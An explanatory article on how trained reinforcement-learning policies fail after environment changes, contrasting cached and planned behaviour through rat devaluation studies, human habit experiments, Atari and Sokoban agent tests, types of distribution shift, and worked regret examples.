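# How trained policies fail when the environment changes, and what to do about it

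## Cached behaviour and planning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn what to do from reward. The agent may be a program, a robot or an animal. Some of its actions lead to reward, and over many repetitions it comes to favour those actions. By the end of training it has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

A policy that earned reward in one environment may fail in another, and how badly it fails depends on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent with cached behaviour stores the results of past reward, as preferences for certain actions or scores attached to them, and acts on these without predicting what the action will do this time. An agent that plans predicts the consequences of its options when it has to choose, and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. An observer may see no difference between the two while the environment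 stays the same. After a change, a planner with up-to-date predictions can drop an action that is no longer useful, while a cached policy repeats it until new experience has weakened the stored preference enough, or indefinitely if the agent no longer learns. People who rely on a learned agent therefore have reason to ask when a behaviour will continue after it has stopped being useful, and what prevents this.

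*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) traces the distinction between cached behaviour and planning to a dispute in animal psychology between Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. Thorndike held that reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response but is not itself part of what the animal learns. Tolman held that animals learn something more like a map of which actions lead to which outcomes. Psychologists now distinguish habitual from goal-directed behaviour, and computer scientists make a matching distinction between model-free and model-based learning. Model-free learning acquires values or actions directly from reward, while model-based learning acquires a world model, an internal account of what follows from each action in each situation, and uses it to compute actions.

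### A rat, a lever and a food magazine

A hungry rat sits in a box with a lever and a recess called a food magazine. When the rat presses the lever, a pellet drops into the magazine, and the rat has to put its head in to get it.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) sets out the standard vocabulary, which fits this box easily. A state is the agent's situation, including everything about the past that affects what happens next. Here "nothing delivered yet" and "pellet in the magazine" are two states. Pressing and entering are the actions. A transition is the step from one state to the next that an action produces, and it may be random. Reward is a single number the agent receives after each action, such as 1 when the rat gets a pellet and 0 otherwise. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The trained rat's policy is to press when the magazine is empty and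 enter when it holds a pellet.

Pressing the lever earns nothing in itself, though. To explain why a reward-driven agent would ever press, the theory needs a measure that reaches past the next moment. This is the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a pellet that arrives one step late is worth 0.9 of a pellet now. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state under its policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then, in this example, chooses as well as it can. Entering the magazine when a pellet is in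 it has a value of 1. Pressing the lever at the start has a value of 0.9, because the press itself earns no reward and the pellet comes one step later.

### A tree and a table of numbers

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, drew this task in two ways. One drawing is a tree: each action is a branch, and each branch ends in a named situation. The other keeps one number per action and nothing else. Side by side, with the discount of 0.9 added (Daw and colleagues leave discounting out, so that their lever press scores a full 1), the two look like this:

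| State | Action | Tree: what follows | Table: stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing delivered | Press lever | Pellet falls into the magazine | 0.9 |
| Nothing delivered | Enter magazine | No food, trial ends | 0 |
| Pellet in magazine | Enter magazine | Rat gets the pellet, worth 1 | 1 |
| Pellet in magazine | Press lever | No food, trial ends | 0 |

The tree and the table lead to the same behaviour. An agent with the tree traces the branches, finds the pellet at the end of "press, then enter", and presses. An agent with the table compares 0.9 with 0 and also presses. Daw and colleagues call the second method caching, which means giving an action or situation a single number that sums up its long-run future value.

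The sum doesn't record which rewards went into it. A stored 0.9 could stand for a food pellet one step away, a 90 per cent chance of an immediate pellet, or an immediate sip of sugar water that the rat likes slightly less. If the rat now stops wanting pellets, the table can't show whether the lever's 0.9 should fall to zero or stay where it is. Drummond and Niv stress that this problem isn't limited to one algorithm, because the breakdown of the total is not stored and so no computation at the moment of choice can recover it. A driver who acted purely on cached values could hear on the radio that the road home was closed and have no way to use the news.

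### Learning the numbers, or computing them

The usual way to learn a cached value is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate with the help of the one that comes next. In a common version, Q-learning, the agent makes this update after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action just taken, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces it. The reward received is r, and the next state is s′. Max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value among the actions a′ available in that state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of what the action was worth. The agent observes the first term but estimates the second from its own table. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, which is positive if things went better than the stored value implied and negative if they went worse. The step size α (alpha),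 between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

Suppose every value starts at zero and α is 0.5. On the first successful trial, pressing the lever brings no reward and leads to a state whose values are still zero, so the lever's value stays at zero. Entering the magazine then brings a pellet, and the value of entering rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, pressing the lever leads to a state where entering the magazine is worth 0.5. The new estimate for the lever is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the lever's value rises to 0.225. With repetition, the lever's value approaches 0.9 and the value of entering the magazine approaches 1. The pellet affects the lever's value only through the value of entering the magazine. After each update, the agent can discard the episode.

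A planner does its work at the other end, when it has to act. It stores the world model p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that state s′ and reward r will follow if it takes action a in state s. For each available action it then computes

Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over everything that might follow, and V(s′) is the value of the state that the action would lead to. This is a one-step lookahead, and the planner takes the action with the highest result. If it has no value for s′, it can look ahead again from there, and again, until the trial ends. In the rat's box, pressing leads to a pellet in the magazine, entering then yields 1, and so pressing comes out at 0.9. Entering straight away comes out at 0.

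The formulas for temporal-difference learning and lookahead both contain a reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Temporal-difference learning uses the reward and state that the agent has just observed, while lookahead uses those that the world model predicts.

### What a change undoes

Suppose the rat learns, away from the lever, that the pellets are no longer worth having, because it has eaten its fill of them or has come to associate them with illness. Experimenters create this situation with a procedure called outcome devaluation. If the rat is a planner, only the pellet's reward changes in its world model, from 1 to 0. When it next looks ahead, it recalculates the value of pressing the lever as zero, so it has no reason to press.

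The cached value of the lever is still 0.9, because it is updated only when the rat presses the lever, and the rat has not done so since the change. On the first new trial, the press produces no error, since it leads as always to a state with a stored value of 1. The rat then enters the magazine and finds a worthless pellet, and the value of entering drops to 0.5. The lever's value falls to 0.675 on the second trial and 0.45 on the third. The further an action is from the reward, the later its value changes. If training has ended, so that α is in effect zero, the lever's value stays at 0.9 permanently.

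A maze example in Sutton and Barto's textbook adds a case where the animal can switch to a better option. A rat makes two turns and ends in one of four boxes, worth 0, 4, 2 and 3. It has learned to go left and then right, to the 4. Someone then puts it directly into that box, where it finds a reward of only 1. On its next run, a planning rat will turn right twice and collect the 3, even though it has not run from the start to the first box since the reward dropped. It combines what it knows about the route with what it learned in the box. A rat with cached values has to run the maze, possibly many times, before its first turn changes.

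A rat that stores only the policy, as a direct link from each junction to a turn, knows even less. Dolan and Dayan (2013) point out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that action preferences alone convey strictly less information than long-run values. These preferences record which action to take but not how much is at stake.

A planner also has to learn that the environment has changed, because an outdated world model will lead it to the outdated action. It also needs more computation each time it acts. With two actions per step, looking twenty steps ahead means more than a million possible sequences, whereas the cached agent compares two numbers. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory. This is sensible while the environment stays the same, because once the values have converged, the cached choice is the best choice. Daw and colleagues treat the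 two methods as serving the same ends, with each more reliable under different conditions.

### Between the two ends

Few sizeable agents are purely model-free or model-based. Dolan and Dayan describe a spectrum from model-free to model-based control, and there are several intermediate forms.

The most common way to combine planning with cached values is to plan a few steps ahead and use a cached value for whatever lies beyond. According to Drummond and Niv, expert chess players report doing something similar. In the middle of a game they rarely calculate far ahead and rely on knowing which positions tend to turn out well, while near the end they work through the relevant lines in full. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned its values by temporal-difference learning in games against itself, then used them in a search a few moves ahead. Deeper search gave better moves but took longer. Sutton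 and Barto note that searching to the end of the episode with a perfect model removes the effect of bad stored values entirely; a shallower search is still affected by them.

Planning with inherited cached values can produce odd behaviour. For example, a rat might have an accurate world model, in which pellets are now worthless, but look only one step ahead and use an old cached value of 1 for the state "pellet in magazine". At the lever, it computes the value of pressing as 0 + 0.9 × 1, so it presses. Once the pellet has dropped, the rat can see by looking one step ahead that entering the magazine brings nothing, so it leaves the pellet there, even though it used planning for both decisions. Real rats can behave similarly. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which sated animals kept pressing a lever but largely gave up the next action in the chain, though a short planning horizon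 is only one possible explanation.

An agent can also learn a world model without using it to plan at the moment of action. Sutton and Barto's Dyna architecture learns a model, generates imagined steps from it in the background, and applies the temporal-difference update to these steps as if they had really happened. When it has to act, it looks up a stored value. Its behaviour is therefore cached, but the stored values can adjust to a change in the model without any new lever presses, provided the background updates cover the right steps in time.

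Another intermediate is the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each future state, with later visits discounted, and multiplies this by what each state is currently worth. For the lever, it might store 0.9 of a visit to the state of having a pellet. If pellets become worthless, 0.9 times zero is zero, and the rat stops pressing at once. But if the magazine jams shut while pellets keep their value, the stored 0.9 is wrong and the rat keeps pressing. The agent adapts when the value of an outcome changes but not when its actions stop producing that outcome, which is a reason to be wary of calling any agent "flexible" without naming the kind of change.

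Cached behaviour can depend on context more than the word "habit" suggests. A person can walk home without thinking and still turn left at the correct corner, and Drummond and Niv write that habits can be "exquisitely context dependent". Cached policies in machines can be too. In large problems an agent cannot store a separate number for every state, so it uses a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, to compute the value or the action from a description of the state. That description may include a long stretch of the past, and a cached policy can respond to all of it.

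Suppose the rat's state includes how full its stomach is, and it trained on both hungry days and full days. It could store one value for pressing when hungry and another for pressing when full. It would then stop pressing promptly after a large meal without any lookahead, though someone watching might well conclude that it was thinking about the pellets. But if the pellets started making it ill, and illness had never come up in training, the rat would still press when hungry, because it would have only the value it had stored for pressing when hungry.

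## Testing whether a behaviour is cached or planned

A rat that stops pressing a lever after a large meal may have predicted that pressing would produce a pellet it no longer wants, or it may have looked up a value it stored for pressing on a full stomach. Watching the rat for longer won't show which it did, so the experimenter needs a change after which the stored values and a fresh prediction would lead to different actions. The rat must know about the change, must not have practised under it, and must act before it can learn from the new results.

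### Outcome devaluation in rats

Outcome devaluation meets these conditions in four steps.

1. Train the rat to press a lever and collect food from the magazine.
2. Take it away from the lever and make the food worthless, by pairing it with illness or by letting the rat eat its fill. Treat some other rats the same way, but with a food that the lever never produced.
3. Put the rat back with the lever, deliver no food, and count the presses over a few minutes.
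4. Offer the food freely, to check that the rat really has gone off it.

If the rat presses less than the comparison rats, it is using its knowledge of what the lever produces. If it presses as much as they do and afterwards refuses the food, the pressing is cached. If it keeps pressing and then eats the food, the test has failed, because the rat still had a reason to press.

The magazine is empty in step 3 because a rat acting on cached values would soon behave like one that plans if it received the worthless food. In the previous section's worked example, the lever's stored value had halved by the third trial. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, give the same reason for withholding tomato juice and chocolate milk from the people they tested. But withholding food also makes a rat press less, even when it still wants the food, so the experimenter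 can interpret a fall in pressing only by comparing it with the fall for a food that kept its value.

Rats respond to devaluation after moderate training and ignore it after extensive training. Adams first showed this, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of studies that confirmed it. But the number of sessions alone is a poor guide to whether a behaviour is cached. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began with the lever sliding into the box, and the thirteen rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive after six. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes 44 rats that worked for alcohol, earning it with every third press on average. After at least 100 sessions, the rats as a group still pressed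 less when they had drunk their fill, though some became more sensitive to devaluation over time and others less. A salient cue seems to speed up caching, and a close link between pressing and reward may slow it down.

A choice between two outcomes also seems to protect against caching. Daw, Niv and Dayan noted in their 2005 paper that rats trained on two actions for two different foods stay sensitive even after extensive training. They argued that caching needs more experience when there is more to learn, so planning stays the more reliable method for longer. The two-outcome version is also a better test, because each rat serves as its own comparison. In *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, rats had free access to either pellets or sugar solution for an hour, then ten minutes with both levers and no rewards. The next day the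 experimenters repeated this with the other reward. They scored each rat as

(presses for valued − presses for devalued) / (presses for valued + presses for devalued)

A rat that presses 60 times for the reward it still wants and 20 times for the devalued one scores 0.5, and a rat that ignores the devaluation scores 0.

### A choice in two steps

Devaluation can test for planning only at the end of training. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that detects signs of planning while people are still learning (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). In each of 201 trials, a person chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the other has the reverse odds. On the second screen, the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person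 has to keep learning.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose that someone picks the symbol that usually leads to pink, lands on blue, and wins. A cached learner credits the symbol it chose and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner credits the blue screen, and the other symbol is the better way to get there. If blue is now worth 0.2 more, the other symbol gains 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the chosen one only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the planner leans towards switching. After a loss on a rare transition, it leans towards staying. Researchers therefore measure how often a person repeats the first choice and calculate

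(stay after common win − stay after rare win) − (stay after common loss − stay after rare loss)

A purely cached learner ignores the type of transition and scores about zero. A planner scores above zero.

The 17 participants did some of each. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice whatever the transition, as caching predicts, but the transition also mattered, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes the two values:

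Q = w × Q(planned) + (1 − w) × Q(cached)

The median weight on planning was 0.39. Even a high weight is only indirect evidence of planning, because a policy that remembers the last trial could store "switch after a rare win" as a cached response. This is a particular worry with artificial agents, which can practise the task for millions of trials.

If the two-step score measures the same thing as devaluation, people who score high should also stop working for a worthless reward. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested 90 people who played two such games side by side, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each choice cost a cent. After 200 trials, participants learned that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would earn them nothing. Over the next 20 trials, with results hidden, many people stopped paying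 to play for the useless coins, while many others played both games equally often. Each standard deviation increase in the planning measure was associated with 1.26 more points on the ten-point scale of devaluation sensitivity. A second experiment with 95 people found the same pattern for the choice between symbols.

Two smaller studies used separate tasks for the two measures. Friedel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71, but in only 13 men. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, found one of 0.43 in 25 people, but a straight-line fit explained under 6 per cent of the variation. The correlation in that study came mostly from how reliably people responded for rewards that still counted, which may depend as much on memory or attention as on planning. A two-step score therefore gives some indication of how a person will respond to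 devaluation, but it cannot replace a devaluation test.

In all three studies, the strength of cached learning in the two-step task did not predict who would keep working for a devalued reward. Gillan and colleagues point out that a devaluation test cannot show whether a person persists because the habit is strong or because planning is weak. Their results fit weak planning better.

### The dispute over human habits

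In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported that overtraining makes people, like rats, less sensitive to a drop in a reward's value. Their participants pressed keys to earn two snack foods, ate one of the foods until it lost its appeal, and then returned to the keys. People with one day of training pressed less for that food, while people with three days of training kept pressing for it.

Other laboratories could not reproduce this. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) found that one-day and three-day groups responded to devaluation alike, and their data favoured "no difference" by about four to one. Pool and colleagues, working at several sites, and Gera and colleagues, who scanned participants' brains as Tricomi's team had, also found no effect of extra training. But Pool's and Gera's teams both noticed that most people in both groups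 had hardly changed their behaviour. They concluded that one day of the task is enough to produce habits, so two more days have nothing to add.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who is full now may want a snack later, and the participants didn't have to eat what they won. Others may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment, or pressed keys because they were bored.

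In their own experiment, published in July 2026, they replaced food with money. Participants pressed keys to win pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount towards a payment of up to €15. One group trained for two blocks on a single day and the other for twelve blocks over three days. Participants then saw a message that one of the two prizes would now reduce their money. The test followed immediately, with no prizes delivered. The researchers analysed 107 of the 123 participants, excluding those who had not learned which picture went with which prize.

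Extra training again made no difference to average sensitivity. Nearly everyone now pressed less for the harmful prize. A statistical clustering put 71 people in a clearly sensitive group and 36 in a less sensitive one, though most of the 36 had also changed their behaviour somewhat. The sensitive group included 40 of the 52 people with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training, the opposite of what we would expect if habits grew with training. People who still rated the harmful prize as fairly pleasant changed their pressing least. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams and found the same relation between how far each person had gone off the food and how much their pressing changed. They also found a flaw in the clustering method. Some people in their own data never pressed for the harmful prize during the test, yet the method labelled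 them insensitive because they had pressed so little beforehand that their pressing could hardly drop.

This is good evidence that many of the apparent habits came from incomplete devaluation, but some may be real. The correlations between devaluation and behaviour were modest, from 0.20 to 0.32 across the three datasets. The new experiment also replaced food with money and a full stomach with a written announcement, and it had no comparison group using the old method, so the improvement could have more than one cause. The coin experiment by Gillan and colleagues is evidence against this explanation. Participants had four seconds to grab coins from the screen and took an average of 5.4 valuable ones and 0.6 useless ones, so the devaluation had clearly worked. Many still paid to play for the useless coins, and how selectively a person grabbed coins did not predict who would.

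Time pressure may explain part of the disagreement. Hardwick and colleagues taught people to press a particular key for each of four images, over one session or four days, and then swapped the keys for two images. They used a forced-response task, in which participants had to answer at a set moment, sometimes almost immediately. The group trained for four days pressed the old key more often, but only when they had little time to prepare. With more time, both groups answered correctly. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) also reports stronger habits after 600 trials than after 200, most visibly in the fastest responses. These results suggest that people store responses and that planning overrides them when there is time. If so, a test without time pressure would miss these habits. However, the forced-response task changes which key is correct, not the value of the reward,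 so it measures something slightly different from devaluation.

Another test for caching keeps the reward valuable but changes whether the action helps to get it. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), pressing a key initially raised the chance of a reward from 0 to 60 per cent. In the test phase, pressing still gave a 60 per cent chance but waiting gave 90 per cent, so every press lowered the person's expected earnings. Overtraining produced no detectable habit here either.

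A test for caching works only if the change removes the agent's reason for acting, and testers need to check this for each agent. A purchasing program that keeps ordering a discontinued part may be running a stored routine. But it may still be earning credit for every order, in which case its persistence is not evidence of caching.

### Making games easier for trained agents

Researchers can change an artificial agent's environment far more freely than a rat's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on old Atari console games. It overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. Most variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. A harder game may lower an agent's score simply because it is harder, but an agent that had learned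 to play in the intended way should cope with an easier one.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down. An earlier study by Delfosse and colleagues had found that trained agents use the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. Maps of what the network responds to had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. In the HackAtari version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but most of the agents went from winning almost every point to losing almost every point.

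Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. The agents had trained only on the original games, typically for 200 million frames, and their parameters stayed fixed during the test. PPO and IMPALA, two of the algorithms in the table, adjust a policy directly, while M-DQN learns action values, much like the Q-learning in the previous section but with a neural network instead of a lookup table. Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

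| Game and change | PPO | M-DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 20 → −16 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 34 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped at the edge | 31 → 39 | 34 → 40 | 33 → 11 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 13,588 → 81 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's own boxer coloured red | 99 → −1 | 95 → −2 | 94 → −3 |

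The human comparison group came from an online recruitment platform and numbered 128 or 134, since the paper gives both figures. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. For people and agents alike, the researchers expressed the change relative to the original score, after subtracting what random play would earn:

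change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

A value of −100 per cent means that the player now does no better than chance. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, and by a lot in 11 of them. They fell slightly in a bank-robbing game where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. IMPALA generally lost less than the other standard agents, but it still lost over half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

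Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels coped better with colour changes but still failed on many gameplay changes. The most robust of these agents, which choose their actions with decision trees, lost about 20 per cent of their performance overall.

These results are strong evidence that a high training score is a poor guide to how a fixed policy will cope with a change, even a helpful one. They are much weaker evidence about whether the behaviour is cached. When the agent's own boxer turns red, the network may no longer recognise which boxer it controls, and a planner that relied on the same visual recognition would fail too. Two of the agents that receive the screen as object masks kept winning that match. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to her joey but also scores by punching monkeys, and the agents had come to favour punching. Removing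 the monkeys removed the agents' target, so the near-zero scores may reflect the wrong goal more than an outdated routine. A later section covers this distinction using two games, CoinRun and keys-and-chests.

The comparison with humans is also uneven. People had 15 minutes to learn the new version as they played, with the score in front of them, while the agents could not learn at all. People also had a lifetime of experience with other games and moving objects, whereas each agent had trained on a single version of one game. The experiment included no planning agents. Even the newest agent, i-DQN from 2025, learns action values without a world model, like the older ones. Blüml and colleagues discuss Dreamer, which does learn a world model, but they did not test it. The section on planning describes a more direct test of whether such agents would do better, which changes the reward in one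 small part of the environment.

In a closer counterpart to the rat experiment, the change in reward would have to appear in the agent's input, in a form it has learned to use. A deployed network usually receives no reward signal, so it can't perceive an edit to the reward function, and if it carries on as before, this shows nothing about how it chooses. The change also has to be a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose a warehouse robot reads a list of what each type of parcel is worth. If it has trained on every possible list, a cached policy can pass the test by storing a response to each one. A better test would hold back some lists from training, or pair a familiar list with a building where the robot has never seen it.

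### Planning inside a network trained without a model

The training algorithm alone doesn't show whether a behaviour is cached or planned, because model-free training doesn't reliably correspond to caching and model-based training to planning. The puzzle game Sokoban provides a counterexample. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

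In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained a network on this game with IMPALA, the algorithm that lost over half its score on ten of the Atari games. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure. It was recurrent, meaning it carried its internal activity from one step to the next, and it processed the board several times before each move. It solved more levels when given extra rounds of processing before its first move. A plain lookup of stored responses should gain little from extra time, so this result hinted at planning, though it did not show what the network did with that time.

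*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) first examined such a network with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For every square of the board, the probes predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They did this far better from the network's activity than from the picture of the board alone, so the activity contained information about the agent's future moves that a simple classifier could not read off the board.

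Together, the predictions for all the squares form a route. Bush and colleagues found that this route became more accurate over successive rounds of processing. Pieces of it grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced some pieces that led nowhere. This resembles a search far more than the retrieval of a stored answer.

A probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity directly. They took the pattern that a probe associated with a move such as "step onto this square from the left" and added it at chosen squares to encode a different route. In levels with a short and a long route, they encoded the long one, and the agent usually took it. This showed that the internal route was steering the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues, in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That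 Plays Sokoban* (2024), also redirected an agent by changing its internal activity. Their agent sometimes walked in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more rounds of processing before it had to commit to a push.

The method depends on knowing what a plan would look like. In Sokoban a plan is a path on a grid, and the network's internal activity has the same grid layout, so the researchers knew what to probe for and where. In an agent that writes software or runs a factory, a failed probe might only mean they had looked for the wrong thing.

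Planning also does not protect the Sokoban network from outdated predictions. If the boxes began to slide when pushed, the network might plan just as thoroughly and still choose the wrong move. An agent's owner would still need to test it on the kind of change they expect it to meet, even with proof that it plans.

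## Working out what has changed and what it costs

An owner has to describe the expected change before choosing a test of this kind. "The robot is moving to a new building" could mean a slippery floor, unfamiliar shelves or different parcel priorities, and a policy that works under one of these changes may fail under another. The description should cover what changes, how fast, what causes it and whether the agent can detect it. The owner can then estimate the regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with the best behaviour available.

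### Describing a change

A change can reach an agent in five places. The examples are for a robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse.

| What changes | Example | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | One customer's parcels are no longer urgent | Stored values, and the rewards in a world model |
| Dynamics | A new floor makes braking slower | Stored values, and predictions of what follows an action |
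| Observations | A new camera shows colours differently | The agent's recognition of the state it is in |
| Commands | An update swaps the left and right wheels | The effect of each action |
| Situations | Water floods an aisle for the first time | Possibly nothing, but nothing stored may apply |

The last row is easy to confuse with the others. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference between real and virtual drift with a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. In real drift, the robot starts being punished for touching that object, so its learned response is now wrong. In virtual drift, a new object appears that the robot should not touch. Its learned responses are all still correct, but it may treat the new object like the old one.

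The speed of a change affects what an agent should do with its past experience. After a sudden change, old experience is misleading, so the agent should drop it quickly. During a gradual change, recent experience is still roughly right, so the agent can keep averaging if it gives older results less weight. If conditions recur, as they do with the seasons, the agent should keep what it learned and reuse it when they return. A cached policy can do this too if its input includes the date, just as the rat could store separate values for hungry and full days.

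The cause may lie outside the agent or in its own behaviour. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, name four sources of change after deployment:

- **Action-induced change.** A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, it moves that driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next.
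- **Changes in the environment's dynamics.** Seasons turn, markets shift and hardware ages, whatever the agent does.
- **Evolving goals.** The people in charge change their priorities, or a regulator changes the rules, and the reward function changes with them.
- **Emergent novelty.** The agent meets a sequence of events that its training never contained. The most dangerous cases are rare and very costly events that it has in effect learned to treat as impossible.

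These categories overlap because the first names a cause and the third names a component. For example, a recommender that shifts its users' tastes fits both, because it has changed its own rewards. Recording cause and component separately is useful because an agent that causes the change will cause it again after retraining.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also considers how an agent could find out about a change. It labels each change by source, timing and observability, so an unannounced switch in rewards is "reward/abrupt/partial". An agent that handles announced switches may only have learned to respond to the announcement, so a test with announced switches is weak evidence about a deployment where the agent would have to infer the change from its results.

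### When the same command does something else

Changed commands deserve separate attention because they can ruin a policy even when nothing in the environment has changed. In the first section's notation, they alter p(s′, r | s, a), as a slippery floor does, but the fault is in the connection between the policy and the machine.

Attri's *ActionShift* is a benchmark for this problem in which a simulated robot arm picks, pushes, pulls and stacks cubes. The physics and the tasks stay fixed, but the interface that turns the policy's numbers into movement varies in seven ways: which number controls which axis, each number's sign, its scale, whether it specifies a displacement or an absolute position, the frame of reference, the delay, and whether the gripper command is inverted. The policy gets no direct information about which version is in use.

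The trained policies succeeded in up to 100 per cent of attempts when the interface was known, but in only 0 to 0.7 per cent when it was hidden. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations failed as badly as those trained by reward, so the weakness doesn't seem specific to reinforcement learning. The arm moved in the wrong direction, and no error message appeared.

Much of the lost performance could be recovered without retraining. Attri put an adapter between the policy and the arm. The adapter made a few small test movements, compared the results with a list of nine candidate interfaces, and translated the policy's commands accordingly. On one set of cube-picking trials, this restored the success rate to 98.7 per cent. The rate was 45.8 per cent with an adapter that was given the seven kinds of variation but no list of candidates, and it stayed at zero with one designed to learn the interface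 from ordinary movement.

By contrast, when commands took effect two to four steps late, even a translator given full details of the interface reached only 2.7 per cent on picking and 15.3 per cent on pushing. A new policy, trained with random delays and given its last four commands as part of its input, reached 52.8 and 41.5 per cent. A correct diagnosis therefore doesn't guarantee that the old policy can be made to work again. The benchmark covers only four simulated tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to real robots.

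### Two exits

The reward lost to a change is easiest to see in a small example. An agent starts in a hall with two corridors, each leading to an exit on the fifth step. The first exit gives a reward of 4 and the second a reward of 2, and there are no other rewards. With a discount of 0.9, a reward on the fifth step is multiplied by 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The first corridor is therefore worth 2.62 at the start and the second 1.31, so a trained agent takes the first.

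| First exit pays | Second exit pays | Old policy earns | Best available | Regret per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.62 | 3.94 | 1.31 |

Suppose the reward at the first exit falls to 1. A fixed policy still gets 0.66 per run, although 1.31 is available. A planner that records the new reward after one visit will take the other corridor on its next run.

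An agent with cached values that is still learning comes somewhere in between. With a step size of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after n visits the stored value of the last step is

1 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ

This is 2.05 after ten visits and 1.94 after eleven, when it first drops below 2, the value of the last step to the other exit.

But the agent chooses a corridor at the start, and the values of earlier steps take longer to change, as with the rat's lever. The value of entering the first corridor doesn't change until the fifth run, and it takes 56 runs to fall below the second corridor's value of 1.31. By then the agent has given up about 37 units of discounted reward.

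A step size of 0.5 would cut the 56 runs to 11, but it would make the stored values more sensitive to noise. If the exit's reward varied randomly from visit to visit, the stored value of the last step would fluctuate about 58 per cent as much as the reward itself, compared with 23 per cent at a step size of 0.1. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which small steps reduce the influence of single noisy observations but make estimates slow to respond to change.

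### Losses and missed opportunities

If the first exit instead stays at 4 and the second rises from 2 to 6, the regret is twice as large as before, but an agent that never tries the second exit never finds out. Each run brings the 4 that its stored values predict, so the temporal-difference error is zero and the values don't change. Planning alone doesn't help, because the planner's world model still has the second exit at 2. Monitoring average reward won't reveal the change either, because the average stays at 4.

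Occasional experiments would reveal the improvement, but slowly. A cached learner with a step size of 0.1 needs 47 visits to the second exit before its value estimate for that corridor exceeds its estimate for the first. If it tries the second exit once in a hundred runs, that takes about 4,700 runs. A planner that tries the second exit equally often needs about a hundred runs, because one visit is enough.

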